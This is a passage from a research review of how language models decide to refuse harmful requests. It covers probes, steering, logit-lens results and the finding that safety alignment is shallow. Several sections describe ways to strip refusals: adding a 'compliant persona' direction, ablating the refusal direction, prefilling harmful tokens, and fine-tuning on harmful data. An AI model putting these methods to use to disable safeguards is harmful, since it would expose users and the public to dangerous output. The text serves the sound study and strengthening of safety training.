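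When Li and Harris restored all the skipped layers together only during prompt processing, harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 42% to 10%. Restoring them only during answering reduced harmful answers to 36%. But restoring them only during prompt processing also raised over-refusal from 12% to 28% on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. With the layers restored at both stages, over-refusal was 7%. Some of the safety gain from prompt processing may therefore have been a general readiness to refuse, which the computation during answering then corrected.

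In a similar but single example from Li and Harris, patching in an activation from a harmful request was enough to start a refusal but not to sustain it. They took a harmless request for a tutorial on repairing security flaws and replaced its layer 16 activation at the last prompt token with one from a matched harmful request. The model first wrote that it was not capable of providing tutorials, then outlined the harmless repairs anyway.

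Other interventions work best much earlier. The forum post *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, intervening around layers 8 to 11 of 32 had the strongest causal effect, although the refusal directions looked most alike in the later layers. Its author infers that the decision forms early and the later layers pass it along. But an early change also has more layers left to act through, so its strong effect does not by itself show that the decision forms early.

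*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) intervened on weights instead of activations. It copied weights from RealSafe-R1-7B, a safety-trained reasoning model, into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model it derives from. Copying layer 8 alone produced about half or more of the refusals that copying a whole block of neighbouring layers did. A second pair of models produced at most two refusals in the same test, too few to support a conclusion. The experiment shows where safety training stored a change that helps produce refusals, but the refusal itself could still form in later layers that use layer 8's output.

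### When the refusing words appear

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* also applies the logit lens to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, all of which begin "I'm sorry, but I". In each, the researchers tracked "sorry" and the word that opens the refusing clause, such as "cannot". At layer 18 of 28, neither word was the top prediction in any refusal. At layer 22, "sorry" ranked first in 14 refusals and the clause word in 10. By layer 23, "sorry" ranked first in all 17.

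The researchers warn that this "does not identify a causal refusal decision point", with good reason. "Sorry" is the third token of the answer, so the model has already run all 28 layers for "I" and again for "'m" before computing it. The phrase is also close to a formula, since 87 of the model's 91 refusals on the harmful prompts in this benchmark open with the same words. In layers 22 and 23, the model is retrieving the next word of a refusal it has already begun. The probes could predict the refusal before the model had generated any of these words.

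Using the logit lens on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zhou and colleagues found an intermediate stage between about layers 16 and 24 of 32, where harmless requests produced loosely positive words and harmful requests produced negative ones. The opening words of an answer or a refusal replaced these only in later layers. The base model did not show this pattern, so the researchers propose that safety training links early detection of harm to negative words in the middle layers, which the last layers turn into a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* describes a similar order in Gemma-2-9B-IT, where features at layer 9 concern content such as step-by-step guides and features at layer 31 concern the language of refusal.

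The method is much less useful for reasoning models, whose first words open the reasoning trace rather than the answer. In the model that *First Token Matters* (2026) examines, "okay" or "Okay" was the top prediction in each of the last three layers, with a probability of up to 0.64. Words that typically begin a refusal fell in rank in the deep layers, even on requests that the model later refused, so a researcher who looked only at the first token would miss the coming refusal.

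### Sarvam-30B: from harm signal to refusal

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* applies all three kinds of measurement to Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. Each layer after the first is a mixture-of-experts layer, which contains 128 small networks called experts and sends each token through six of them. The researchers wanted to know why the model may refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in another language. They used pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

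The model did detect harm in the Indian languages. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction for each language, and at layer 11 these directions nearly coincided, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. At the same layer, a probe identified the prompt's language only 40% of the time, compared with 99.6% at layer 1 and 96% at layer 18. The harmfulness direction best separated refused requests from answered ones at layer 9, but even there the two groups overlapped considerably.

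The researchers also compared activations from refusals with activations from compliant answers. The difference between them stayed within 6 degrees of perpendicular to the harmfulness direction, with a cosine similarity that never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value. Its magnitude grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18.

The researchers conclude that the model writes the refusal late and in a separate direction. The growth in size is weak support for this, because differences between activations often grow with depth whatever they represent. For example, in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) measured a direction for a compliant persona in Llama-3.1-8B, and its size grew from 4.9 at layer 20 to 61 at the end. Harm and refusal can also be connected even if their directions are at right angles, since a layer can read one direction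 and write another.

A single-pass steering test checked that connection by adding the harmfulness direction at layer 10. Compared with no steering, the log-probability of a refusal word was 1.70 higher at layer 10, 1.62 higher at layer 12 and 0.62 higher at layer 14, but 1.31 lower at layer 18. The study describes this as a decay within about two layers, but most of the loss came after layer 12. The test may also have been too strict. Without steering, the log-probability at the output was −38.4, which makes a refusal word practically impossible as the next token. If the model was about to open its reasoning trace, a refusal word would have been unlikely at that point whether or not the model eventually refused.

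The recovery score of 0.65 for steering at every generated token means that the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, with a 95% interval of 50% to 78%. This steering, also at layer 10, caused refusal of only 4% of harmless prompts, and a random direction of the same size recovered about 13% of refusals. The effect depended strongly on the layer:

| Layer steered (of 0 to 18) | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
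|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts that changed to refusal | 87% | 93% | 80% | 47% | 29% |

The figure for layer 10 is 80% here and 65% in the main estimate. The percentages in the table are consistent with about 15 prompts per layer, and a gap this large is not surprising with so few. The difference between layers 8 and 10 could also be due to chance, but the fall from layer 8 to layer 14 is too large for chance to explain.

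The researchers take the fall as a sign that the model commits to refusing or complying at around layers 11 to 12. But the fall could also come from their using the same steering strength at every layer. If activations grow with depth, the same push has less effect in later layers.

Multiplying each component's output by the sensitivity of the refusal score to that output gives an estimate of the component's contribution to the refusal. In layer 18, the experts pushed towards refusal (+9.5) and attention pushed against it (−8.9), while the estimates for all other layers were near zero. This method describes only the effect of small changes, and it misses much of what matters in earlier layers. Steering at layer 8, for example, had a large effect despite that layer's near-zero estimate, so the method is better at locating the last step than at finding everything the refusal depends on.

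Because the two forces were so nearly balanced, changing either one could change the outcome. Halving the output of attention at layer 18 made the model refuse 54% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered and only one of 35 harmless ones, and did little damage to its general ability to predict text. Doubling the output of the experts recovered half of the refusals, but the test included only six prompts and the model's text degraded. Editing a few individual attention heads had no effect.

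The model's refusals can still change at the last layer, well after the harm signal has lost most of its influence. The steering results put the commitment point near layers 11 and 12, but the model can still fail to express a refusal after that. The researchers suspect this happens in the Indian languages. At layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language, but at layer 18 at most two were.

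The researchers repeated part of the work on Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, which did not reason in writing. It complied with 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English. Experts in its last layer, 47, promoted refusal, and attention at layer 40 opposed it by an equal estimated amount. Amplifying the experts raised refusal by 24 percentage points, to 59%, but stronger amplification garbled the output. The researchers did not test the claims about generation on this model, so the evidence that refusal needs a signal renewed at every token comes from Sarvam-30B alone, and that model's reasoning trace may explain the result. A judge model produced most of the labels, without a large human check.

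### A compliant persona that suppresses refusal

Zhong and Li also found that a late intervention can override refusal. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B system instructions either to answer every question fully or to withhold and deflect, and took the difference between the resulting activations as a "compliant persona" direction. Adding this direction at layer 20 cut refusals on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen.

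Many of the answers that replaced refusals were not harmful. In Llama, 42% of the steered answers counted as harmful and 56% as degenerate, meaning they neither refused nor did harm and were typically incoherent or off topic. The steered model still answered all 50 harmless prompts coherently, so the steering had not simply broken it.

Zhong and Li then tried to bring refusal back. In Llama, adding the refusal direction at layer 14 raised refusals to only 2.6%. Adding it at layer 22 raised them to 42.8%, and adding it at both layers 22 and 24 raised them to 65.5%. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%, while removing a random direction at layer 22 left them at 1.6%. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts after the model computes refusal and blocks the refusal from being expressed.

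Part of this pattern arises because the researchers added the persona at layer 20. Removing the direction there cancels what they had just added, and removing it at layer 18 is too early to help. The results at later layers are more informative. Removing the direction at layer 22 still restored refusals to 85.9%, but removing it at layer 24 restored them only to 49.8%, apparently because the persona's effect had by then spread to other directions. To show that layers 20 to 22 are special, the researchers would need to add the persona at other layers and get the same result.

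The contrast between early and late refusal steering is also hard to interpret. When the refusal direction was added at layer 14, one judge flagged 98% of Llama's answers as unsafe, while another found almost no harmful information in them. Adding the direction this early may have disrupted the answers rather than produced a refusal signal that the persona direction then blocked. "Persona" may also be too specific a name for that second direction. Half of the instructions used to derive it told the model to refuse, withhold or deflect, so it may mostly represent willingness to answer. It does point partly away from the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. The experiment does show that a strong change at 63% depth in Llama can still prevent a refusal.

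### Is harm "detected in the middle" and refusal "written late"?

"Detected in the middle, written late" describes Sarvam-30B reasonably well, but detection happens earlier in most of the other models. In the three models that Collu and colleagues tested, probes found harm in the first quarter of the layers. Even in Sarvam-30B, steering worked well at layer 5, so later layers can use a harm signal that arrives early. The signal is stronger in the middle layers and, in Sarvam-30B, nearly the same there in every language.

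The words of a refusal form in the second half of the layers. They appeared late in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the components that most directly raised the refusal score were in the last layer of both mixture-of-experts models. But these results don't show at which layer the decision to refuse forms, since it could form halfway through and the remaining layers could produce the wording.

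The intervention results suggest a longer stage between detecting harm and wording the reply, in which the model turns the sign of harm into a tendency to refuse. Layers 18 to 21 of 32 mattered in FlexiDepth, and the harm signal lost its influence around layers 11 and 12 of 19 in Sarvam-30B. Foo and Lee's ablations in Qwen2.5-Omni had their largest effects just past the middle. These depths are all roughly 55% to 65% of the way through the models. But the interventions differ too much to show that they act on the same step, and the early effects in Llama-3.1-8B do not fit the pattern.

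### Why one model's layer number does not carry over

The simplest obstacle to comparing layers across models is that models have different numbers of them. Layer 18 is the last layer of Sarvam-30B, a little past halfway in Llama-3.1-8B and little more than a quarter of the way through Qwen-3.6-27B. Using relative depth helps but does not solve the problem, because the directions that Arditi and colleagues selected came from between 26% and 78% depth. Training does not require a model to perform a given step at a given depth, so two models could perform the same step at different depths.

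Even in a single model, the answer depends on the method. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which studies how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, took its refusal direction from layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 16 of Phi-4-mini. Other researchers arrived at quite different layers for the same Llama model:

| What researchers did in Llama-3.1-8B | Layer (of 32) | Source |
|---|---|---|
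| Found the strongest causal effect on refusal | 8–11 | *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms* |
| Added the refusal direction early | 14 | Zhong and Li |
| Chose a refusal direction for ablation and steering | 18 | *Risk and Refusal* |
| Restored most refusals by removing the added persona | 20 | Zhong and Li |
| Predicted the model's own refusals best | 24 | *Refusal-Gated Decoding* |

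These numbers are compatible because they measure different things. Some of the differences also come from the researchers' choices. Zhong and Li fixed layer 20 in advance as the place to add the persona, and a probe's best layer can be only slightly better than the others. Studies may also number layers from zero or one, which shifts a result by one layer.

In some models, a layer number does not specify how much computation has taken place. The Ouro models in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* reuse their layers, so the same layer runs both early and late.

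## Is judging a request harmful a separate step from refusing it?

In many models, harmfulness can be detected inside the model well before a refusal forms. This suggests that the model first registers that a request is harmful, and a separate step then determines whether it refuses. Experiments on several open models support this, and researchers have found requests where the harm judgement and the refusal decision don't match. But the two steps are less separate in some models than in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, an edit that weakens refusal also makes the model worse at moral judgement.

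The distinction matters when a model needs repair. Suppose a model answers a harmful request written in an unusual encoding. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) gives two possible explanations. The encoding may have stopped the model from representing the harm, in which case the model needs more or better safety data. Or the model may have represented the harm but not used that information, in which case the link to refusal needs fixing. The refusal rate does not distinguish between these cases. The researchers tried to separate them with a probe but withdrew the attempt because the probe did not transfer reliably to encoded prompts.

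### Four groups of prompts

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) sorted plainly worded requests into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and answered, harmful but answered, and harmless but refused. They included the last two groups, which models handle wrongly, to separate harmfulness from refusal.

For each request, the researchers recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last control token, just before the answer. At both tokens, the model can draw on the whole request. They decided to compare the two after finding that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the control tokens were deleted from the prompt.

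The two groups that the model handled correctly served as reference clusters. With c for the average activation of a cluster and sim for cosine similarity, the position of any other activation h is

s(h) = sim(h, c of refused harmful prompts) − sim(h, c of answered harmless prompts)

A positive score means that h lies closer to the refused harmful prompts. The two groups that the model handled wrongly changed sides between the two tokens:

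| Prompts | At the last token of the request | At the last control token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful prompts | Closer to answered harmless prompts |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless prompts | Closer to refused harmful prompts |

Activations therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by whether the model will refuse at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other control tokens and the tokens just before the end of the request. The last token of the request was the only one where activations for both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model.

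This pattern could also arise if the model's estimate of harm changes between the two tokens, so that it rates a harmless request as harmless at first and harmful a few tokens later. The second grouping would then still reflect the model's estimate of harm, but a mistaken one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that clustering alone cannot rule this out.

They then computed a harmfulness direction, the difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless requests at the last request token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Harmfulness and refusal directions are also separable in two larger reasoning models, as *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* finds in GPT-OSS-120B and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* finds in Sarvam-30B.

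However, a low cosine similarity is weak evidence that a model represents harm and refusal as separate concepts, because the similarity depends on which tokens the directions are taken from. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a similarity of 0.16 between the harm direction at the last request token and the refusal direction at a later token. The similarity rose to 0.977 when both directions came from the last request token. The two directions are computed from largely overlapping prompts, so they are bound to look alike at a single token, and the lower similarity may partly reflect the difference between tokens.

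Training provides a better reason to treat judging harm and refusing as separate steps. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models' refusals changed but their harmfulness signal hardly did. Researchers have tried to use this separation. Zhao and colleagues monitor the harmfulness signal directly with a detector called Latent Guard, while *HARC* (2026) trains the harmfulness and refusal directions to move together.

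### The reply inversion test

Adding either direction to a harmless request makes models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families refuse it. A refusal therefore can't show whether the harmfulness direction changed how the model judges the request or only made it more likely to refuse. Zhao and colleagues designed the reply inversion test to separate these effects.

They described what the user wanted and asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. In ordinary conversation "No" is a refusing word and "Certainly" an accepting one, but here a judgement of harm calls for the accepting word. If steering makes a cake recipe seem dangerous, the answer should change to "Certainly". If steering only promotes refusing words, the answer should stay at "No". The typical results were:

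| What the user wants | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

The harmfulness results are the more convincing of the two. In this test, a direction that makes the model refuse ordinary requests instead made it produce an accepting word, which a general push towards refusal would not do.

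The refusal results are harder to interpret. On the cake request, the model answered "No" both before and after steering. If the refusal direction had also made the request seem harmful, its push towards "No" could have hidden the change. Asking for neutral labels, such as "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless, would remove this problem.

The word "refusal" also has an unusual meaning in this test. In reply to a reader's question, Zhao and colleagues explained that the "refusal rate" they plot is the rate at which the model answers "No", which is not the same as declining to answer. They suggested that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by making the model produce words with a refusing meaning. They said that if the model were free to answer in its own words, steering would sometimes make it decline and sometimes make it say something like "No".

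Reblitz-Richardson tried to repeat the result, with mixed findings. Adding a harm direction flipped 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5-14B and, at first, 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter test, which fixed the size of the added vector and compared the harm direction with random ones, the harm direction flipped none of Llama's replies and moved them slightly towards "safe". The first Llama result may therefore have come from the vector's size rather than its direction. The test no longer supports a usable harm direction in Llama, although a failure at one strength doesn't rule one out.

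### How signs of harm lead to refusal

If harm and refusal are separate, something has to connect them. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* works backwards from the refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B-IT. The researchers measured R, the extent of the activation along the refusal direction at layer 15 of the last control token. They then computed the gradient of R at layer 5, which is the small change to the activation there that would raise R fastest. For a sparse autoencoder latent with direction dᵢ, the score at one token is

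scoreᵢ = dᵢ · ∇R

and they added up the scores over all the tokens of the prompt. Latents with high positive scores should promote refusal, and those with negative scores should reduce it.

They tried this on three requests that the model normally answers, about hugging a person, testing a new bacterium in a laboratory and getting a client to transfer a payment. For the hugging request, the top latents included ones for sexual content and domination, while those for greetings, farewells and social gestures scored lowest. For the payment request, the top latents included ones for scams and deceit. Adding one of the top latents to the prompt tokens made the model refuse, and its stated reason matched the latent. For instance, it refused the laboratory request over concerns about a dangerous pathogen after they added an "infectious disease" latent.

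The refusals show that these features can act on the refusal direction from early layers. The matching reasons are weaker evidence, because models often write justifications that have little to do with the cause of the refusal, and a strong disease feature would probably make any text mention disease. The researchers also chose prompts close to the border between refusing and answering, and they report that the method is sensitive to phrasing and gives less readable results on clearer cases.

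Researchers at Anthropic have traced the same connection in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's closed models. They used attribution graphs, which estimate, for a single prompt, how much each learned feature contributes to later features and to a chosen output word. The model had learned in training to open refusals with "I apologize", so they traced backwards from the word "I".

One graph covers a plain request for instructions to make a bomb. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for dangerous weapon requests. Those features and others that mark the text as a human-assistant conversation jointly activate general features for harmful requests and refusals, which promote the output "I".

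A second prompt shows that this process can involve a small inference. The model will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or for cleaning with ammonia, but it declines to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. The model has to combine the two chemicals and represent the danger before it writes the first word of its answer. A refusal can therefore come early in the text and still depend on more than a keyword.

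The researchers then looked for common features across 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen that were consistently influential. These fell loosely into groups by meaning, so the mechanism looks more complex than a single yes-or-no classifier. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, were active mostly in ordinary text. They fed into features for harmful requests in general, which were active mostly in conversations. When the researchers learned the features from pretraining text alone, they found very few for refusal. They suggest that a model learns many kinds of harm separately in pretraining, and that fine-tuning connects them to a general signal that triggers refusal.

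Other results fit this suggestion. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. The forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that in Olmo 3 7B, directions for different kinds of harm share a region of the activation space but remain distinct.

Reblitz-Richardson followed the same model through training. During pretraining, the directions that carry moral content had a cosine similarity of 0.869 to their final form by step 1,000 and 0.999 by the end. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later training left them unchanged. The refusal direction changed much more. Its similarity to the closest equivalent in the base model was 0.155, about twice the top of the range for matched random directions.

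That seems to conflict with Arditi and colleagues, who found that the chat model's refusal direction is already active on harmful prompts in base models. But they tested whether that direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, while Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the base model's own difference between the two groups points the same way. They could both be right, because a direction can separate two groups of prompts while making up only a small part of the difference between them. The studies also used different models.

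Attribution graphs are also incomplete, because they leave out how the model chooses which earlier tokens to attend to, and their features are approximations. The interventions used to check them can be unnaturally strong. On a disguised version of the bomb request, the Anthropic researchers made the model refuse immediately by setting a "make a bomb" feature to ten times its usual activation. More general features for the word "bomb" never raised the chance of an immediate refusal above about 6%. So to refuse immediately, the model had to connect the dangerous topic with a request to do something dangerous, not just represent the topic.

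COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for GPT-OSS-20B, which has 24 layers. The researchers identified features that were active only on harmful prompts. Removing these features eliminated refusal, but adding them to harmless prompts had no effect, even at high strength, so they are necessary but not sufficient for refusal in this model. A probe could detect harm with 91% accuracy by layer 7, but the refusal did not settle until around layer 20. Steering worked best at layers 12 to 17, where it could both suppress and induce refusals.

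COAI Research found that a particular set of detectors was insufficient for refusal, but a fuller representation of harm could still be enough. The finding can perhaps be reconciled with the experiments in which adding a harm feature or a harmfulness direction did cause refusal. The Gemma prompts were already close to the border of refusal, so one more sign of danger could be enough to trigger it. A harmfulness direction averages everything that differs between harmful and harmless requests, so adding it may supply several necessary inputs at once.

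COAI Research also reports that one direction at one layer gives strong control over refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, but Reblitz-Richardson's ablation of a direction from the end of the prompt hardly worked on the same model. The chat format may explain part of the disagreement, because COAI Research found steering far less effective when the prompt used the model's standard chat template, and Reblitz-Richardson took the ablated direction from a prompt in that format.

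### How much moral content does refusal depend on?

Reblitz-Richardson's patching experiment on OLMo-3-7B measures how broad the signal that feeds refusal is. It compares sentences that have moral content with matched sentences that have none, and ranks directions by how much the pairs differ along them. The top k form a moral subspace of size k.

The experiment then uses pairs of requests with similar wording and opposite moral character, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help keeping the employer's accounts honestly. It copies activity from one request to the other, but only along the k moral directions, and computes

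R(k) = effect of copying k moral directions ÷ effect of copying everything

It does this for two outcomes: movement along the refusal direction, and movement along a direction that separates approving from disapproving judgements.

| Moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to moral judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Transfer to refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

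Copying random directions had almost no effect. Copying more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after the third. Copying a single harm direction gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, at least as much as copying all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a perception of harm and not on the rest of the moral content.

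The results support the weaker conclusion that refusal in OLMo seems to use little of the moral content that judgement uses, but much of what refusal does use is still unidentified. The harm direction accounts for only a third of the full effect on refusal, and 76% of that effect lies outside the 16 moral directions. Even if the harm direction and the moral subspace did not overlap, together they would leave more than 40% of the effect unexplained. Refusal may also use moral content beyond harm. With the harm direction removed from the moral subspace, copying the remainder still had about half the effect on refusal, although an effect that small was below what the experiment could reliably detect.

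The gap between judgement and refusal is also uncertain. Refusal plateaued at 0.27 in the first 23 pairs and at 0.20 in 19 new ones, but the new pairs retested only refusal, because the judgement figures came from one fixed set of pairs. The only interval computed for the difference between the two outcomes runs from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the matter would take about 140 pairs. The gap also depends heavily on the layer. It was much smaller at layer 12, where transfer was 0.53 for judgement and 0.43 for refusal, than at layer 16, which the main experiment used.

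OLMo also refuses too rarely for a good behavioural test. As requests rose in severity from household budgeting to money laundering, it refused at most about 17% of requests at any level. The patching results therefore measure movement along an internal direction, and we don't know how many answers would have changed.

A separate ablation experiment suggests that moral judgement has some influence on OLMo's refusals after all. On 100 harmful requests, removing the judgement direction at layer 16 raised the number of refusals from 62 to 74. OLMo still refused all of the original 62, and removing any of five random directions changed nothing. This could mean that moral judgement normally prevents some refusals, or that the judgement direction contains something closer to refusal.

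Removing the refusal direction in the same way barely changed the accuracy of moral judgement (0.75 compared with 0.74). Oddly, it led OLMo to refuse 33 requests it had previously answered and answer 17 it had previously refused. OLMo stopped refusing only when Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction by editing the weights of a different layer.

### Llama-3.1-8B: broad input, early commitment

In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refusal drew on moral content about as much as judgement did, with transfers of 0.85 and 0.79 at layer 12. A single harm direction recovered only 0.59. A broader notion of harm does not seem to explain the difference, because four harm directions together captured no more of the moral content that drives Llama's refusals than four directions for positive and negative sentiment did. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, with a refusal transfer of 0.54, but its 19 pairs were too few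 to show whether its judgement transfer was really higher.

Refusal was also settled at an earlier layer in Llama than in the other models. Reblitz-Richardson tested this on 36 pairs of requests near the severity at which the model refuses about half the time. At layer 16 of 32, copying in activity from the more harmful request raised the refusal signal by 0.142, while copying in activity from the less harmful one lowered it by only 0.014, indistinguishable from zero. At layers 8, 12 and 14, copying from the less harmful request lowered the signal by 0.11 to 0.20. In OLMo and Qwen, it still lowered the signal at the middle layer.

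In Llama, then, evidence that a request is harmless seems to stop affecting refusal somewhere between layers 14 and 16, although evidence of harm could still raise the refusal signal at layer 16. Other changes can still prevent a refusal after that point. Zhong and Li suppressed nearly all of this model's refusals by adding a compliant persona at layer 20.

Llama also differed from the other models in the ablation results. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from the weights of one layer in each model, then measured refusal on harmful requests and accuracy on 48 questions about moral scenarios.

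| Model | Refusals, before and after | Moral judgement accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% → 0% | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% → 0% | 0.875 → 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 47.5% | 0.75 → 0.604 |

Llama lost seven correct answers out of 48. Removing random directions of the same size left its accuracy at about 0.747, so general damage from the edit probably didn't cause the drop. At half strength, the edit lowered accuracy by 0.083 while the model still refused 90% of the harmful requests, so the loss of refusal didn't cause the drop in accuracy.

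The refusal and judgement directions had a lower cosine similarity in Llama (0.08) than in OLMo (0.10) or Qwen (0.32), yet Llama was the model in which removing one direction clearly damaged the other. This is another reason not to treat directions at right angles as separate mechanisms.

Reblitz-Richardson argues that Llama's refusal direction carries moral content because Llama's refusals depend on it. A poorly estimated direction could also carry moral content. This edit removed only about half of Llama's refusals, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed nearly all of them in the older Llama-3 8B by ablating the refusal direction at every layer. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that an optimised direction damaged other abilities less than one computed as a difference in means. With a better direction, Llama might lose its refusals and keep more of its moral judgement.

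Reblitz-Richardson proposes that models that draw on broad moral content commit early, while models that rely on a narrow harm cue commit late or, like GPT-OSS-20B, stay open to reversal by supplied reasoning. The models in this comparison differ in too many other ways to test the idea. A fairer test would train an ordinary version and a reasoning version from the same base model, then measure breadth and commitment in each.

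## Is refusal settled by the end of the prompt or in the first words of the answer?

A model could continue or abandon a refusal at every token it writes, whichever layers the refusal depends on. One view is that the model determines whether it will refuse while processing the prompt, and the answer only carries this out. The other is that the first few words of the answer mostly determine the outcome, because a model tends to continue whatever it has started to write.

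The two views overlap at the first word, because the model computes that word's probabilities at the last control token, in the same pass that finishes processing the prompt. They disagree about whether the state left by the prompt continues to control the answer after that, or whether the words already written take over.

### What safety training changes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes a model's first few output tokens. They call this shallow safety alignment. Refusals in the models they studied were uniform. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

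To locate the effect of training, they compared chat models with their base models one token at a time, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the trained model gives each possible next word w the probability p(w), and the base model gives it q(w), then

D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) · ln[p(w) / q(w)]

The result is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose that only two words are possible at the start of an answer. The trained model gives "Sorry" 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is

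0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 = 1.146

Now suppose that a harmful answer is already under way, and the model can continue with either "However", which would begin a refusal, or "Next". The trained model gives these words probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90, and the base model gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence is only about 0.02. Training has doubled the chance of a late refusal, but both models are still very likely to continue the harmful answer.

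Qi and colleagues found that chat training had changed how Llama and Gemma models begin an answer to a harmful request far more than how they continue a harmful answer. They took harmful answers that another model had written, ran them through the chat and base versions, and measured the divergence between the two versions' predictions at each token. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

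A second experiment started the base models' answers with a refusal and let them write the rest. Without this opening, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. The rate fell to 14.4% with "I apologize" and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma 7B base model, the figures were 85.4%, 14.1% and 1.0%. The Llama and Gemma chat versions, with no opening, gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time, so a base model with the longer opening was about as safe as its chat version.

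Base models have learned from ordinary text that an apology of this kind leads to a refusal. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely. But the experiment doesn't show that the base models judged the requests harmful, since the same opening would presumably make them decline a request for a cake recipe too. Training still has to teach the model which prompts call for that opening.

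### Why training concentrates on the first words

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training data does little to teach a model to refuse after it has started to comply. People rarely write example answers that begin to help with something harmful and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never trained to recover from one.

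Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how training updates a model. If the model gives the correct next word a probability p, training raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.9 for an opening word with p = 0.1, but only 0.05 for a word later in the refusal to which the base model already gives a probability of 0.95.

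Their measurements on two Llama base models agree with this. The average probability of the next word rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers. But their formal proof assumes that this probability comes close to 1, while they treat values around 0.5 as high for ordinary language. The proof therefore describes an idealised case, though real models should show the same tendency more weakly.

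### Training a model to recover from a bad start

To fix this, Qi and colleagues trained the model on the missing examples. They paired each of 256 harmful requests with both a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the refusal directly followed the request. In the other half, it followed the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k chosen at random from 1 to 100. The resulting text is incoherent, but training on it teaches the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer, a position it would rarely reach by itself. To preserve the model's other behaviour, the researchers also included harmless instructions paired with its original answers.

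They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat and measured how often it gave harmful answers under three kinds of pressure:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model also diverged more from the base model at later tokens, as intended. Its win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model improved most on the test that most resembled its training, and it remained vulnerable to further fine-tuning on harmful data.

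Another experiment supports the importance of the first words more directly, because protecting them during fine-tuning preserved most refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. After standard fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time. When they strongly discouraged changes to the first five output tokens and only weakly discouraged changes to later ones, the rate was 4.6%.

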